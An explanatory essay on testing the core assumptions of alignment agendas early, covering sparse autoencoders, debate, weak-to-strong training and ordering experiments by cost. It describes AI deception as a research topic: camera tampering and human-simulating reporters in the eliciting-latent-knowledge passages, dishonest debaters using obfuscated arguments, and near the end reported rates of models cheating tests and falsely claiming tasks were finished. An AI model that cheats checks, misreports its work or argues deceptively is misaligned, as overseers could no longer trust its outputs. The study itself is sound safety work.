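# Designing cheap, decisive experiments to test an alignment agenda's core assumption early

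## Research agendas, their core assumptions, and what makes a test cheap and decisive

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems act as their developers and users intend, including future systems more capable than the people overseeing them. Much of the technical work is organised into research agendas, which are multi-year programmes each built around one approach to making AI systems safe. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, a yearly catalogue of the field, describes agendas by their theory of change (the argument for how the work would lead to safer AI), their standing critiques, some of the people involved and sometimes a headcount. It estimates that 10 to 50 full-time staff work on unlearning, which tries to erase dangerous knowledge from a trained model.

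A theory of change can rest on many assumptions. Arb Research's summary of the theory of change for "iterative alignment", the practice of correcting a model's outputs through further training, has eight clauses that use the word "assume", one of them hedged with "maybe". Researchers can patch an agenda if some of its assumptions turn out to be false. The core assumption is the one that, if false, would remove most of the agenda's value, however well the researchers do everything else.

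Miranda (2026), in a draft essay for students of research methods at Stanford, offers a quick way to recognise a core assumption, which is to ask whether the project would fail if the assumption were false. If the project would survive, the core assumption is somewhere else. Miranda complains that researchers tend to treat a research goal like a homework set, working on all the parts at once and spending weeks perfecting some of them before anyone knows whether the central idea works. His remedy, which he credits to his Stanford colleague Michael Bernstein, is to test the central idea first, using the experiment that can answer the question with the fewest resources.

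Here, a test is decisive if at least one plausible result would change whether the work continues.

### Activations, linear probes and sparse autoencoders

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, the model computes a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, has 26 layers and computes 2,304 activations per token at each layer.

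A linear probe is the simplest way to read something off them. Researchers collect prompts with labels, say harmful and harmless, record the activations, and fit one weight per number so that the weighted sum comes out high for harmful prompts and low for the rest. For a prompt of $n$ tokens with activations $\mathbf{x}_1, \dots, \mathbf{x}_n$ and weights $\mathbf{w}$, a common version takes the average

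$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \mathbf{w}^\top \mathbf{x}_j$$

and raises a flag above some threshold. Probes cost very little to run because the model has to compute its activations anyway, as Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, point out. Their findings fed into probes that Google now uses to catch misuse of its Gemini models. Probes do make mistakes: in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026), probes for harmful requests flagged 29% to 42% of benign prompts that merely sounded harmful. And a probe only finds what someone thought to label.

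A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labels. It is a second, much simpler network that learns to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few directions, each hoped to stand for one concept. The motivation is that single neurons often respond to several unrelated things. According to the superposition hypothesis, this happens because a model stores more features than it has dimensions, giving each feature its own direction and using only a few at a time. The SAE tries to recover those directions. It approximates an activation $\mathbf{x}$ as

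$$\mathbf{x} \approx \sum_{j=1}^{m} z_j \mathbf{d}_j$$

where the $\mathbf{d}_j$ are learned directions and nearly all the strengths $z_j$ are zero. Training, in the standard version, penalises both the reconstruction error and the total size of the $z_j$. The number of directions $m$ is large: 73,728 for Gemma-2-2B in the experiments of Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*.

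*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), an early paper on sparse autoencoders (SAEs), mentions the dream of "enumerative safety", meaning a complete list of a model's features from which one could guarantee that the model will not deceive anyone. The agenda's core assumption is that a model's activations split into concepts a person can use. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, an interpretability team at Google DeepMind that tested SAEs in 2025, doubted that a model contains a canonical set of "true concepts", but they thought an imperfect decomposition might be good enough for jobs like detecting deception. The weaker assumption, that the concepts are useful even if they aren't canonical, is the one worth testing, partly because nobody has a list of the true concepts to compare against.

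### Debate

Debate is a proposal for supervising AI systems on questions too hard for a human to check. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) sets it up as a zero-sum game between two AI systems. Both answer the same question, then take turns making short statements. A human judge picks the system that said the most true and useful things, and training rewards that system.

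Their example is a question about where to go on vacation. Alice answers Alaska. Bob answers Bali, which is warmer, and the judge leans towards Bob. Alice replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. They continue until one side has nothing left that would change the judge's mind. The judge sees only the line of argument that the two opponents thought worth disputing, rather than every consideration for and against every destination.

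Irving and colleagues base the proposal on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and they say that whether this is true in any given setting is an empirical matter. Their theorem shows that if an efficient algorithm replaces the human judge and both debaters play perfectly, debate can settle any question in the complexity class PSPACE. A judge who inspects a single answer directly can settle only questions in NP, which computer scientists believe is a much smaller class. This result is encouraging about the structure of the game, but it does not show whether a tired human with ordinary biases can follow the argument. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) lists among its assumptions that human judgements reward correct answers reliably enough. For testing purposes, the core assumption is that a weaker judge reaches truer answers when two AIs argue than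 without the argument. The agenda is still active, and *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) calls debate one of the primary approaches to the problem.

### Weak-to-strong generalization

Debate tries to improve the judge. Weak-to-strong generalization accepts a poor judge and asks how much a strong model can learn from one anyway. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied this at OpenAI with a small model in the role of the human. They trained the small model on correct answers and had it label fresh examples, mistakes included. Then they trained a much larger model on those labels. For comparison they also trained the larger model on correct answers, which gives a ceiling. Their measure is the performance gap recovered (PGR):

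$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{strong model on weak labels} - \text{weak supervisor}}{\text{strong model on correct labels} - \text{weak supervisor}}$$

If the supervisor gets 60% of questions right, the ceiling is 80% and the student reaches 70%, the PGR is 0.5.

The core assumption is that a strong model trained on a weaker supervisor's labels ends up better than the supervisor. This isn't obvious, since the student could learn to copy the supervisor's errors. Burns and colleagues argue that a large model already has good internal representations of the task from earlier training on text, so the weak labels only have to bring out an existing ability. Any PGR above zero satisfies the assumption as stated. A plan to oversee systems far more capable than humans would need a PGR well above zero, and a team testing the assumption has to decide how far above.

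### Premise, method and implementation

When an experiment on one of these agendas goes badly, the fault may lie in the premise, the method, or one implementation of the method. With sparse autoencoders (SAEs), the premise is that activations split into usable concepts. The method is to train a network to rebuild each activation from a few directions. An implementation is a specific architecture with a set number of directions, trained on particular text.

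Smith and colleagues found that their SAEs did worse than linear probes at spotting harmful intent in prompts, and they could think of more than one reason. The model may have no single concept of harmful intent, in which case the SAE was working as designed and the probe had picked up a mixture of many concepts. Or the model may have the concept, but the SAE learned it badly. These explanations call for very different next steps, but the team found it "extremely hard" to tell fundamental problems from fixable ones.

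A poor implementation can make a true assumption look false. Korznikov and colleagues generated artificial activations from 3,200 known directions, so that the SAE premise was true by construction. In the simpler of their two settings, one SAE design recovered 99.9% of the directions and three others recovered almost none. A researcher who tried only one of those three could have wrongly concluded that the premise was false. Stopping an agenda whose core assumption is true is a false kill.

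The opposite error is a false pass, where researchers continue an agenda because a test succeeded even though the core assumption is false. In the same paper, SAEs with parts frozen at random values scored nearly as well on the usual metrics as fully trained ones, so a high score is weak evidence that an SAE has found anything.

Weak-to-strong training is just as sensitive to implementation. When Burns and colleagues used a supervisor at the level of GPT-2 to train GPT-4 on language tasks, plain training typically recovered about half of the performance gap. Adding a term that rewards the student for confident predictions, even where it disagrees with the supervisor, raised this to nearly 80%. A team that required 60% recovery to continue would have stopped after the plain version but continued after the modified one, even though both versions tested the same premise on the same two models.

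The two errors also do different damage. After a false kill, people leave and the idea may sit unused for years, with nobody left to discover the mistake. A false pass keeps a team busy on work that cannot succeed, and in alignment it may also lead a developer to believe that a dangerous system is safe.

### Why early tests matter more in alignment, and why they are harder

The field is small, with about 600 full-time equivalents in technical AI safety, up from about 300 in 2022, according to estimates in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*. An agenda with 50 people, the top of Arb Research's range for unlearning, would take up a twelfth of that. Mint's *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, a 2026 column, cites a count of 373 safety staff among more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. The first three companies said the count was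 too low but would not supply their own. The number of people working on systems smarter than humans is probably much smaller. *PSA*, a post from June 2026, argues that almost nobody does so directly, though it acknowledges that it is hard to decide which work counts as direct.

Time may be short as well. Import AI (2026), a newsletter, quotes Sequent, a new alignment research organisation, as saying that superintelligence may arrive within a few years and that it is unclear whether alignment will be ready by then. Sequent was seeking $100–150 million at the time, so it had a reason to stress urgency. But even someone who gives the claim modest odds should worry about an agenda whose false premise would take three years to discover, because there may be no time for a second attempt.

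The tests are hard because researchers care about the behaviour of future, more capable systems, which nobody can measure. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), written at the UK AI Security Institute, argues that researchers cannot safely place an advanced AI where it could do serious harm and watch what it does. They have to work with stand-ins such as honesty tests, models deliberately trained to misbehave, probes, and weaker models, and then judge how far the results carry over. One such stand-in is a proxy task, a measurable task on today's models chosen because success on it should indicate progress toward the real goal.

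Scientists in other fields also make bad judgements, and they usually recover. For much of the nineteenth century, physicists believed that an aether carried light waves, until the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905 forced them to drop the idea. Bowkis and colleagues use this example to argue that alignment researchers can't safely rely on the same process, because deploying a misaligned system could be what exposes the error.

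Stand-ins can differ from the real case in ways that make a false pass more likely. Burns and colleagues name two such differences in their own experiment. Their large models had already read a lot of text written by people at the level of skill the tests demand, so the ability may have been unusually easy to bring out. Future models will also probably predict human behaviour very well, which would make a human supervisor's mistakes easier to copy than a small model's mistakes are now. In debate experiments, weaker AI models are a cheap stand-in for human judges, but *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports that the two behave differently.

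### What "cheap" and "decisive" mean

Korznikov and colleagues needed about 12 hours on a single A100, a data-centre GPU, to train each of their models. Training one ordinary SAE and its three partly random counterparts at one setting would therefore take roughly two days on one chip. The full study trained many more than four models, and the researchers' time surely cost more than the hardware. Still, these costs should be weighed against the years of work that would follow if nobody checked the assumption. Small models and substitute judges keep costs down, but they also make the test differ from the real target.

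A test is decisive if its result determines what people do next, even if it doesn't prove the assumption true or false. Smith and colleagues reasoned that if SAEs were eventually going to help with ambitious goals, they should already do something useful that simpler tools can't. If SAEs had beaten well-built alternatives, or come close by a clearly different route, the team would have had a reason to keep refining them. SAEs lost the comparison, and the team called the result disheartening but said it wasn't enough on its own to change course. Similar failures reported by other groups convinced the team to make SAE research a lower priority. The team had not shown that language models lack usable concepts, and it said explicitly that SAEs still had uses.

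That experiment was therefore decisive only in combination with others, which is probably the usual case. Many careful experiments aren't decisive even in combination. If a team would continue with its agenda whether a new SAE design cuts reconstruction error by 5% or leaves it unchanged, measuring the error may be good engineering, but it is not a decisive test of the agenda.

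## Finding the premise an agenda depends on and attacking it on paper

Research plans don't usually identify their core assumption, so a team has to find it before it can design a decisive test. One way is to write down the chain of claims that leads from the research result to a safer deployed system, and to ask for each claim what would happen if it were false. The team can then pick out the uncertain claims that would make the plan fail if they were false, and try to refute them by argument, which takes people's time but no compute.

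### The chain for debate

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* already lays out most of the chain for debate. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to deploy. In the first stage, debate, exploration guarantees, a solution to the obfuscated arguments problem, and good human input should together achieve outer alignment, meaning that training rewards the behaviour people want. The second stage adds online training, which continues while people use the model. The model should then behave as intended, at least in low-stakes settings, where no single mistake is a disaster.

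A rough marking of the links might look like this:

| Link | What happens if it is false | How uncertain it is |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human judges reward correct answers reliably enough | Training rewards whatever persuades the judges | Very |
| An honest debater can beat a dishonest one of similar ability | Training rewards dishonest arguments, even with careful judges | Very |
| Training tries enough strategies to find the winning ones | The debaters never become as honest as the rules would make them | Very, but other training methods need this too |
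| Online training corrects mistakes that appear after deployment | The model's behaviour gets worse in use | Somewhat |
| No single mistake is a disaster | Corrections come too late | Depends on the use |

If the last link fails for some uses, a developer can avoid using the model for them and still follow the plan for the rest. The first two links have no such workaround, and debate's core assumption, that a weaker judge reaches truer answers when two AIs argue, depends on both. Only experiments with judges can settle the first link, because it is about people, but researchers can attack the second on paper, because it is largely about the structure of the game.

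A chain can also stop too early. A team that ends its chain at "the model tells the truth" would miss the question of whether a truthful model is enough for alignment. Some advocates of debate argue that it is, because people could ask the model what the right thing to do is. The speaker in *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, doesn't accept this and asks whether solving debate would solve alignment at all.

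Writing down the chain of argument seems to have been useful. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* concludes that its own argument "is not strong with current techniques", and the gaps it identifies became the basis for the alignment part of the UK AI Security Institute's research agenda.

### Builder and breaker

Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), describes a method for attacking a plan on paper in *My research methodology* (2021). He alternates between thinking of a plausible way to align an AI and thinking of a plausible story about how that approach fails. One story is enough to rule out a proposal, even if the story is unlikely, as long as it doesn't contradict anything he knows about the world. If he can't find a story, he fills in more details of the proposal, because a concrete proposal is easier to break.

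Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, turn this into a game between a builder, who proposes a training strategy, and a breaker, who describes a case in which it fails. In their running example, an AI operates a vault that protects a diamond. It plans using a predictor, a model that predicts what the security camera will show after any sequence of actions. People watch the predicted videos and approve the plans that look good. But some plans would swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera, and those videos look good too. The predictor's internal computation must reflect the tampering, or its predictions would be wrong, so the problem is how to extract that information.

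The builder first adds a reporter, a second output that shares the predictor's computation and answers questions in words. People train it on simple cases where a weak AI operates the vault and any tampering is obvious, so they can be confident of the right answers. The builder hopes the reporter will also answer honestly in cases people can't follow. This is plausible, since the predictor's computation already represents what is happening and the reporter only needs to translate that into words.

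The breaker then specifies a test case in which the predictor reasons with one Bayes net and people reason with another. A Bayes net is a network of variables in which probabilities link each variable to the ones it depends on. The predictor might have a variable for what is at each point in space, while people have a single variable for where the diamond is, with values like "in the vault" and "in a robber's pack".

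The builder says that in this case the reporter should go through the points in space, find the diamond, and set the human variable accordingly. Christiano and colleagues call this reporter the direct translator.

The breaker describes a different reporter, the human simulator, which works out what a person would conclude from seeing the actions and the predicted video. In the training cases people always conclude correctly, so the two reporters give identical answers and training doesn't favour the honest one. If people ever mislabelled an example, the human simulator would score better, because it would reproduce the mistake. Once the vault's AI finds a form of tampering that people can't see, the human simulator reports that the diamond is safe.

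The builder can still argue that the case is implausible because real neural networks don't reason with one tidy Bayes net. Christiano and colleagues reply that some of a network's reasoning could well resemble one, and that messier reasoning doesn't make the builder's strategy any easier. The builder loses the round and has to propose another strategy.

In the next round, a trusted person operates the vault, tries to fool other people watching, and then labels what happened. A reporter that simulates the watchers now makes mistakes in training. The breaker answers with a reporter that uses human concepts as well as possible. If a human operator could have thought of a hundred software vulnerabilities, this reporter checks for all hundred. It does as well as the direct translator in training but misses an attack that relies on physics no human understands.

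The third round is about methods like debate. The builder lets AI assistants teach the operator whatever they can, and Christiano and colleagues assume for the sake of argument that debate or a similar method makes these assistants honest. The breaker answers that gradient descent, which trains neural networks through many small adjustments, may acquire knowledge much more efficiently than any process of explanation. Christiano and colleagues compare a future version of AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, with a model that can explain why a protein folds as it does. The second could cost far more to train. If so, the predictor could use facts that would not come up in any debate developers could afford to run. The table above is therefore missing a link, the assumption that people can check an argument for whatever the model knows at a cost developers can afford.

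The breaker's counterexample counts only if the model understands the question, has the information to answer it correctly, and still gives a clearly wrong answer. Sometimes the builder can show that a counterexample fails. In one failure story from *My research methodology*, an AI simulates the whole world atom by atom. This turned out to be impossible, because the computer running the simulation would have to simulate itself, but Christiano then found a less extreme version that caused the same problem.

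*Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion*, a later commentary, recommends treating the game as cooperative, since both players want a plan that works. Cooperation matters when one team plays both sides, because a builder trying to win will keep the proposal vague.

### An error that both debaters know about and neither can find

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) attacked the second link in the table. The researchers had people debate physics questions in front of human judges, and changed the rules whenever a dishonest debater found a trick. This fixed many of the tricks. For example, a debater could make an ambiguous statement and choose the convenient meaning later, so the researchers let the opponent question a saved copy of the debater that hadn't seen the rest of the debate. But they found no fix for one trick, in which a dishonest debater built a large argument with an error somewhere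 inside it. Both debaters knew that the conclusion was false, but neither could find the error.

The trick exploits the way debate handles big questions. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that a version of the model's reasoning that people can check may be too long to write out. So the debaters split a claim into subclaims, pick one to dispute, split that one again, and repeat until they reach one a person can judge. If the honest debater can't tell which subclaim is false, he will probably pick a true one and lose.

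Barnes and Christiano illustrate this with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody is known to have factored. Fast tests show that it isn't prime. Suppose a dishonest debater argues that it has no prime factors. She picks a number X and claims that there is no prime factor below X and that there is none above X. At least one of these claims is false, but anyone who could reliably say which would be able to factor the number. The honest debater can only guess which claim is false. He has a valid proof that the primality test works, but she can respond with the same reply he gave her, that one of the steps is wrong and she doesn't know which.

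They don't think this example would defeat debate, because the honest debater could probably persuade the judge that checking a short proof is easier than factoring a huge number. They worry more about arguments in ordinary language, and they give a recipe for these. To defend a false answer, the dishonest debater chooses a related subclaim that is probably true if the answer is right and about 50% likely if the answer is wrong. She argues that the subclaim is true and that it supports the answer, then defends the subclaim in the same way. Eventually she either reaches a true statement, which she can defend honestly, or collects so many false premises that she can support almost anything.

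As far as they could tell, this worked for every physics question they had been studying. Honest arguments didn't look very different. Two partial examples had around 30 steps each, with less than half the argument written out, and a judge often had to be at least 99% confident about a step before siding with the honest debater.

The trick also explains why the PSPACE theorem of Irving and colleagues was too optimistic, since it assumed debaters with unlimited computing power. Barnes and Christiano say that if the debaters can only do efficient computations, the guarantee shrinks to the class MA, which contains the questions that have a short proof a judge can check efficiently using random numbers. MA is only a little better than NP, the judge's limit without debate.

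Barnes and Christiano kept working on the problem. They suggested restricting debate to kinds of argument in which debaters can reliably find flaws, or finding other grounds for trusting what a model has learned from data.

### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, change the rules so that the honest side no longer has to find the error. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, assigns each one a probability. Alice then chooses one subclaim and says whether Bob's probability for it is too low, too high or about right. They repeat the process on that subclaim, and a human judges the last subclaim they reach.

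Apart from some scaling between rounds, Alice's reward for a disputed claim is

$$s\,(z - p)$$

where $p$ is Bob's probability that the claim is true, $z$ is 1 if it turns out to be true and 0 otherwise, and $s$ is $+1$ if Alice said "too low", $-1$ if she said "too high" and 0 if she accepted Bob's figure. In the last round, $z$ comes from the human. In earlier rounds it comes from Bob's own estimates for the next set of subclaims, so Alice earns rewards by catching him in an inconsistency. Bob loses whatever Alice gains.

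Suppose Alice has hidden one false subclaim among ten, and neither player knows which one it is. Bob gives each subclaim a probability of 90%. If Alice says in the last round that one of these probabilities is too low, she gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 one time out of ten, so on average she gains nothing. If she says it is too high, the gains and losses are reversed and her average gain is still zero.

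The hard part of the proof is showing that Bob can always find suitable probabilities. They don't have to be correct, as long as Alice can't tell them apart from the truth on average. Bob can find them by playing Alice against herself many times and adjusting the probabilities. This takes more computation than Alice uses, and how much more depends heavily on the number of subclaims per round. With $q$ subclaims, the bound on Bob's computation contains the factor $2^{3q}$, which is about a billion for ten subclaims, so the method needs to split claims into only a few subclaims at a time.

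An honest Alice has to satisfy two assumptions to be sure of winning. She must be able to answer every subclaim correctly if asked, and her argument must be stable. An argument is $\rho$-stable if, whenever each subclaim has at most a probability $\varepsilon$ of coming out wrong,

$$\Pr[\text{the conclusion changes}] \le \rho\,\varepsilon$$

Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two thirds of published studies found effective. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong before the majority disappeared, so $\rho$ is 4. If each study has a 1% chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a 4% chance of changing. In a proof with 20 steps that must all hold, $\rho$ is 20, and a 1% chance of error in each step could add up to a 20% chance that the conclusion fails.

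The new protocol saves effort over writing out the full argument only if $\rho$ is much smaller than the number of subclaims. In an argument where every step has to hold, $\rho$ equals the number of subclaims, so the protocol saves no effort.

Bob can defend against a dishonest Alice without either assumption. If she makes an unstable argument full of claims that nobody can check, he can still win on average. But this means the protocol also rejects true answers when the only arguments for them are unstable.

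Barnes thinks this limitation leaves the original problem mostly in place. Commenting on *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), a summary of the work, she praised the mathematics but said that it shouldn't change anyone's view much on whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. She reasoned that a judge could always have stayed safe by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated. She wanted a way to accept the honest arguments that look the same, and she doesn't think the protocol handles her original examples. Jacob Pfau, one of Irving's colleagues, replied that most people who knew about the problem should change their views significantly on learning that it threatens only the acceptance of true answers. Barnes seems right about the practical stakes, because developers would have little use for the protocol if it rejected most of the true answers they needed.

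Brown-Cohen and Irving show that a stable argument exists whenever a claim has enough independent evidence behind it. They don't know how often real questions meet that condition, or whether a human judge could tell that two pieces of evidence are independent. The theorems also describe what happens when both players have found their best strategies, which ordinary training may not produce.

The second link in the table is now more precise. For the questions that matter, an AI must be able to find an argument that stays correct when some of its parts turn out to be wrong. Researchers can test this on real questions. Pfau suggested having debaters argue over whether a textbook uses one theorem to prove another, with only the debaters able to see the proof, and checking how often the honest side can find such an argument.

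### How much a counterexample on paper should count

Builder and breaker rejects a strategy after finding one plausible way it could fail, even an unlikely one, so it will reject some strategies that would have worked. It would reject weak-to-strong training in the first round, because a student that copies its supervisor's mistakes fits the weak labels better than one that corrects them. But when Burns and colleagues tried it, the student corrected many of the mistakes. A team that relied only on the paper argument would have missed this and might have wrongly abandoned the approach.

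Another complaint is that every round adds a new speculative danger, and designers end up with odd solutions because they are trying to avoid all the dangers at once. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, asked Christiano in the comments on *My research methodology* how he decides that a failure story is good enough to abandon an approach. Christiano said he treats a story as plausible until someone shows that it isn't, and that this is a low bar.

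ARC focuses on the worst case mainly because Christiano and colleagues fear that a method that works on human-level AI could fail soon afterwards, with little warning and no time to invent another. They would rather have a method that works however capable the models become. They also think the worst case may be easier to study. Thinking of one way a method could fail is quicker than finding out how it behaves in practice, and a team can examine many strategies on paper in the time it takes to implement one. If every strategy fails, the team may at least learn what makes the problem hard.

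Christiano wanted theoretical and empirical work to go on in parallel, because he thought there was about a 50% chance that no big theoretical insights were coming and that only empirical work would matter. Even if the theory succeeded, he expected practical work to take far more effort in the end.

This is a good defence of ARC's choice of problem, because ARC wants a guarantee and a single counterexample defeats one. Someone deciding whether to continue an agenda with a more modest goal also needs to know how likely the failure is. A counterexample on paper can't supply that probability, but it does show what to look for in an experiment. Obfuscated arguments deserve more weight than most failure stories, because people ran into them while debating ordinary physics questions, but Barnes now allows that they might be rare in practice. The honest debaters in her experiments may have used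 poor tactics, and they might have built more stable arguments from independent lines of evidence.

### Premortems and outside reviewers

People are often bad at finding flaws in their own plans. The psychologist Gary Klein proposed an exercise for this, the premortem, which he described in *Harvard Business Review* in 2007. Before the work begins, the leader asks the team to imagine that the project has failed completely. Each person privately writes down reasons for the failure. They read the reasons out in turn, and the leader uses them to improve the plan. Klein thinks this works because people with doubts about a plan often keep quiet, and the exercise gives them permission to speak.

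There is little evidence that premortems find more real flaws. Klein cites a 1989 study by Mitchell, Russo and Pennington, in which people gave more reasons for an event when they treated it as certain to have happened. The events were imaginary, so the study couldn't show whether the reasons were correct. In 2010 Veinott, Klein and Wiggins asked people to evaluate a plan for dealing with a flu epidemic. A premortem lowered their confidence in the plan more than an ordinary critique or a list of pros and cons did. Lower confidence is useful if the plan is bad, but the researchers didn't measure how many real flaws people found. A premortem is probably still worth doing because it takes so little time, especially if the leader asks for specific cases, as a breaker would, instead of accepting general worries like "the models weren't good enough".

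Outsiders can find mistakes that the original team has missed. The first public version of prover-estimator debate had an error in its main theorem. The definition of stability used the probability of each subclaim conditional on the answers to others, when it should have used the probability of each subclaim on its own. Three researchers who later joined as authors found and fixed the error, as Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge in the July 2026 version. This is one anecdote, but mistakes should be easier to spot in a mathematical proof like this one than in a plan written in prose.

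### Language models as reviewers

Language models can review a plan in minutes, and there is some evidence that they can learn to predict which research ideas will work. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen and colleagues (2025) took pairs of ideas from published papers and tested whether models could predict which idea in each pair would score better on a set of benchmarks. They trained a version of GPT-4.1 for the task and gave it a tool for looking up papers. It was right 77% of the time. On questions about natural language processing, it scored 64.4%, against 48.9% for human experts. Models not trained for the task, such as OpenAI's o3, did no better than chance, though later models may do better. On unpublished ideas, which are closer to what a team would want to test, the trained system scored 63.6%.

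That would be useful for choosing between two versions of a method, but less useful for judging a core assumption, because a method can beat its rival on a benchmark while both depend on the same false premise. The system also learned from ideas with known results, and nobody has a comparable set of alignment agendas that succeeded or failed on superhuman AI.

Bowkis and colleagues give reasons to be careful with AI-produced alignment research, and these apply to reviews too. Training a model on human approval tends to leave the mistakes that people don't notice. Models also make mistakes that a human researcher wouldn't, such as naming a file "scheming_test.py", which reveals to the model under test that it is being tested. Some errors are still easy to catch. For example, on impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to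 have finished in 29% of samples. Bowkis and colleagues expect errors to become harder to catch as models take on work that people can't easily check.

They also worry that errors in AI-written research may be correlated. Ten papers by the same AI might each offer evidence that the next model is safe, but if all ten rely on one mistaken theory of how models behave, they provide much less evidence than ten independent papers would. The same goes for ten favourable reviews from copies of one model. Human researchers share assumptions too, but copies of a model also share their weights and training data.

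All this suggests using a language model as a breaker. If it describes a specific case in which the plan fails, a person can check the case, and it doesn't matter much how the model came up with it. If it finds nothing wrong, the team has learned little, and asking more copies of the model won't help much. Nobody knows how many errors would get past people who review research with AI help. Bowkis and colleagues propose a test in which one team prompts a model to hide errors in a collection of papers and another team, with its own AI assistants, tries to catch them.

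## Which premise to test first and how much to spend

Argument alone usually leaves several premises uncertain. The order in which a team tests them matters because experiments cost much more than arguments, and finding a fatal flaw early lets the team skip the remaining tests.

### Reducing uncertainty at the fastest rate

In *Research as a stochastic decision process*, the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt (2018) recommends starting with whichever task gives the most information per unit of time. He used to start projects with the easy parts, then hit a fundamental obstacle in the hard part and have to scrap the plan, along with most of the easy work. Starting with the hardest part isn't reliable either, because "hard" can mean that a task will probably fail or that it will take a long time. By Steinhardt's rule, an unfamiliar step that takes an hour and may fail should come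 before a familiar calculation that takes days and will almost certainly work.

In his example, a project needs both an easy task, with a 90% chance of success in 30 minutes, and a hard task, with a 40% chance of success in 4 hours.

One measure is the expected time saved. If the easy task goes first, there is a 10% chance that it fails and saves the team four hours of work, which is 24 minutes on average. If the hard task goes first, there is a 60% chance that it fails and saves the team half an hour, or 18 minutes on average. By this measure, the easy task should go first, but the difference is only six minutes. If the hard task took two hours, or the easy one had a 95% chance of success, the hard task should go first.

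The other measure is the failure rate. Here a failure can come to light at any moment, with the same chance in every minute of work. If that rate is $\lambda$, a task gets through $T$ minutes without failing with probability $e^{-\lambda T}$. Setting this equal to the chance of success $p$ gives

$$\lambda = \frac{\ln(1/p)}{T}$$

The rate is 0.0035 a minute for the easy task and 0.0038 for the hard one, so now the hard task should go first.

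The two measures disagree because they make different assumptions about when a failure shows. The time-saved calculation assumes that a doomed four-hour task looks fine until the end of the fourth hour. With a constant failure rate, a doomed attempt at the hard task fails after about 102 minutes on average, so trying it first costs less. Steinhardt thinks both assumptions are probably somewhat wrong in practice. Working out the average length of the whole project shows how little depends on the choice:

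| When a failure shows | Easy task first | Hard task first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Only at the end of a task | 246 minutes | 252 minutes |
| At any moment | 170 minutes | 169 minutes |

Choosing the better order saves six minutes at most. Seeing failures as they happen saves more than an hour.

### Sorting more than two tests

Ten tasks have about 3.6 million possible orders, so *Research as a Stochastic Decision Process* treats the time-saved method as intractable, but there is a shortcut. Operations researchers found it while studying problems like factory inspection, where an item has to pass several tests and the inspector stops at the first failure (Sampath Kumar, Sarma and Sekhar, *The Least Cost Testing Sequence Problem*). *Time-critical testing and search problems* (Agnetis, Hermans and colleagues, 2021) credits the shortcut to Mitten and Boothroyd, who each published it in 1960,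 and to Kadane, who published it in 1969.

The proof only needs two neighbouring tests, A and B, with costs $c_A$ and $c_B$ and chances of passing $p_A$ and $p_B$. If A goes first, the team always pays for A and pays for B only if A passes. The expected cost is $c_A + p_A c_B$. If B goes first, it is $c_B + p_B c_A$. A should therefore go first when

$$c_A + p_A c_B < c_B + p_B c_A$$

which rearranges to

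$$\frac{c_A}{1-p_A} < \frac{c_B}{1-p_B}$$

Swapping A and B doesn't affect any other test, because the chance of reaching the pair stays the same and later tests run only if both pass. The team can therefore start from any order and keep swapping neighbours that are the wrong way round without ever raising the expected cost. This leaves the tests sorted by cost divided by the chance of failure.

In Steinhardt's example the ratios are 30/0.1 = 300 for the easy task and 240/0.6 = 400 for the hard one, so the easy one goes first, as before. Sorting by his other measure, the failure rate $\lambda$, is the same rule with a lower estimate of how long each task takes. If work stops as soon as a failure appears, a task takes $(1-p)/\lambda$ minutes on average, and dividing by $1-p$ leaves $1/\lambda$.

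Here is how it might look for three links in the chain for debate, with invented numbers:

| Question | Weeks | Chance of passing | Weeks divided by chance of failing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Can honest debaters find stable arguments on real questions? | 3 | 50% | 6 |
| Do human judges reward correct answers? | 8 | 60% | 20 |
| Does training find the winning strategies? | 12 | 80% | 60 |

The team expects to spend 10.6 weeks in this order, compared with 19.8 in the reverse order, before it either finds a failure or passes everything. A week of arguing on paper with a one-in-five chance of finding a fatal flaw has a ratio of 5, so it would go before all three.

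The rule assumes that the tests are independent, but alignment premises often depend on each other. If honest debaters can't find stable arguments, for instance, human judges will probably do badly too. *Sequential testing problem*, a review by Ünlüyurt (2025), reports that finding the best order becomes NP-complete when results can depend on each other, so nobody knows an efficient method for large cases. A team with only four tests can still compare all 24 orders directly.

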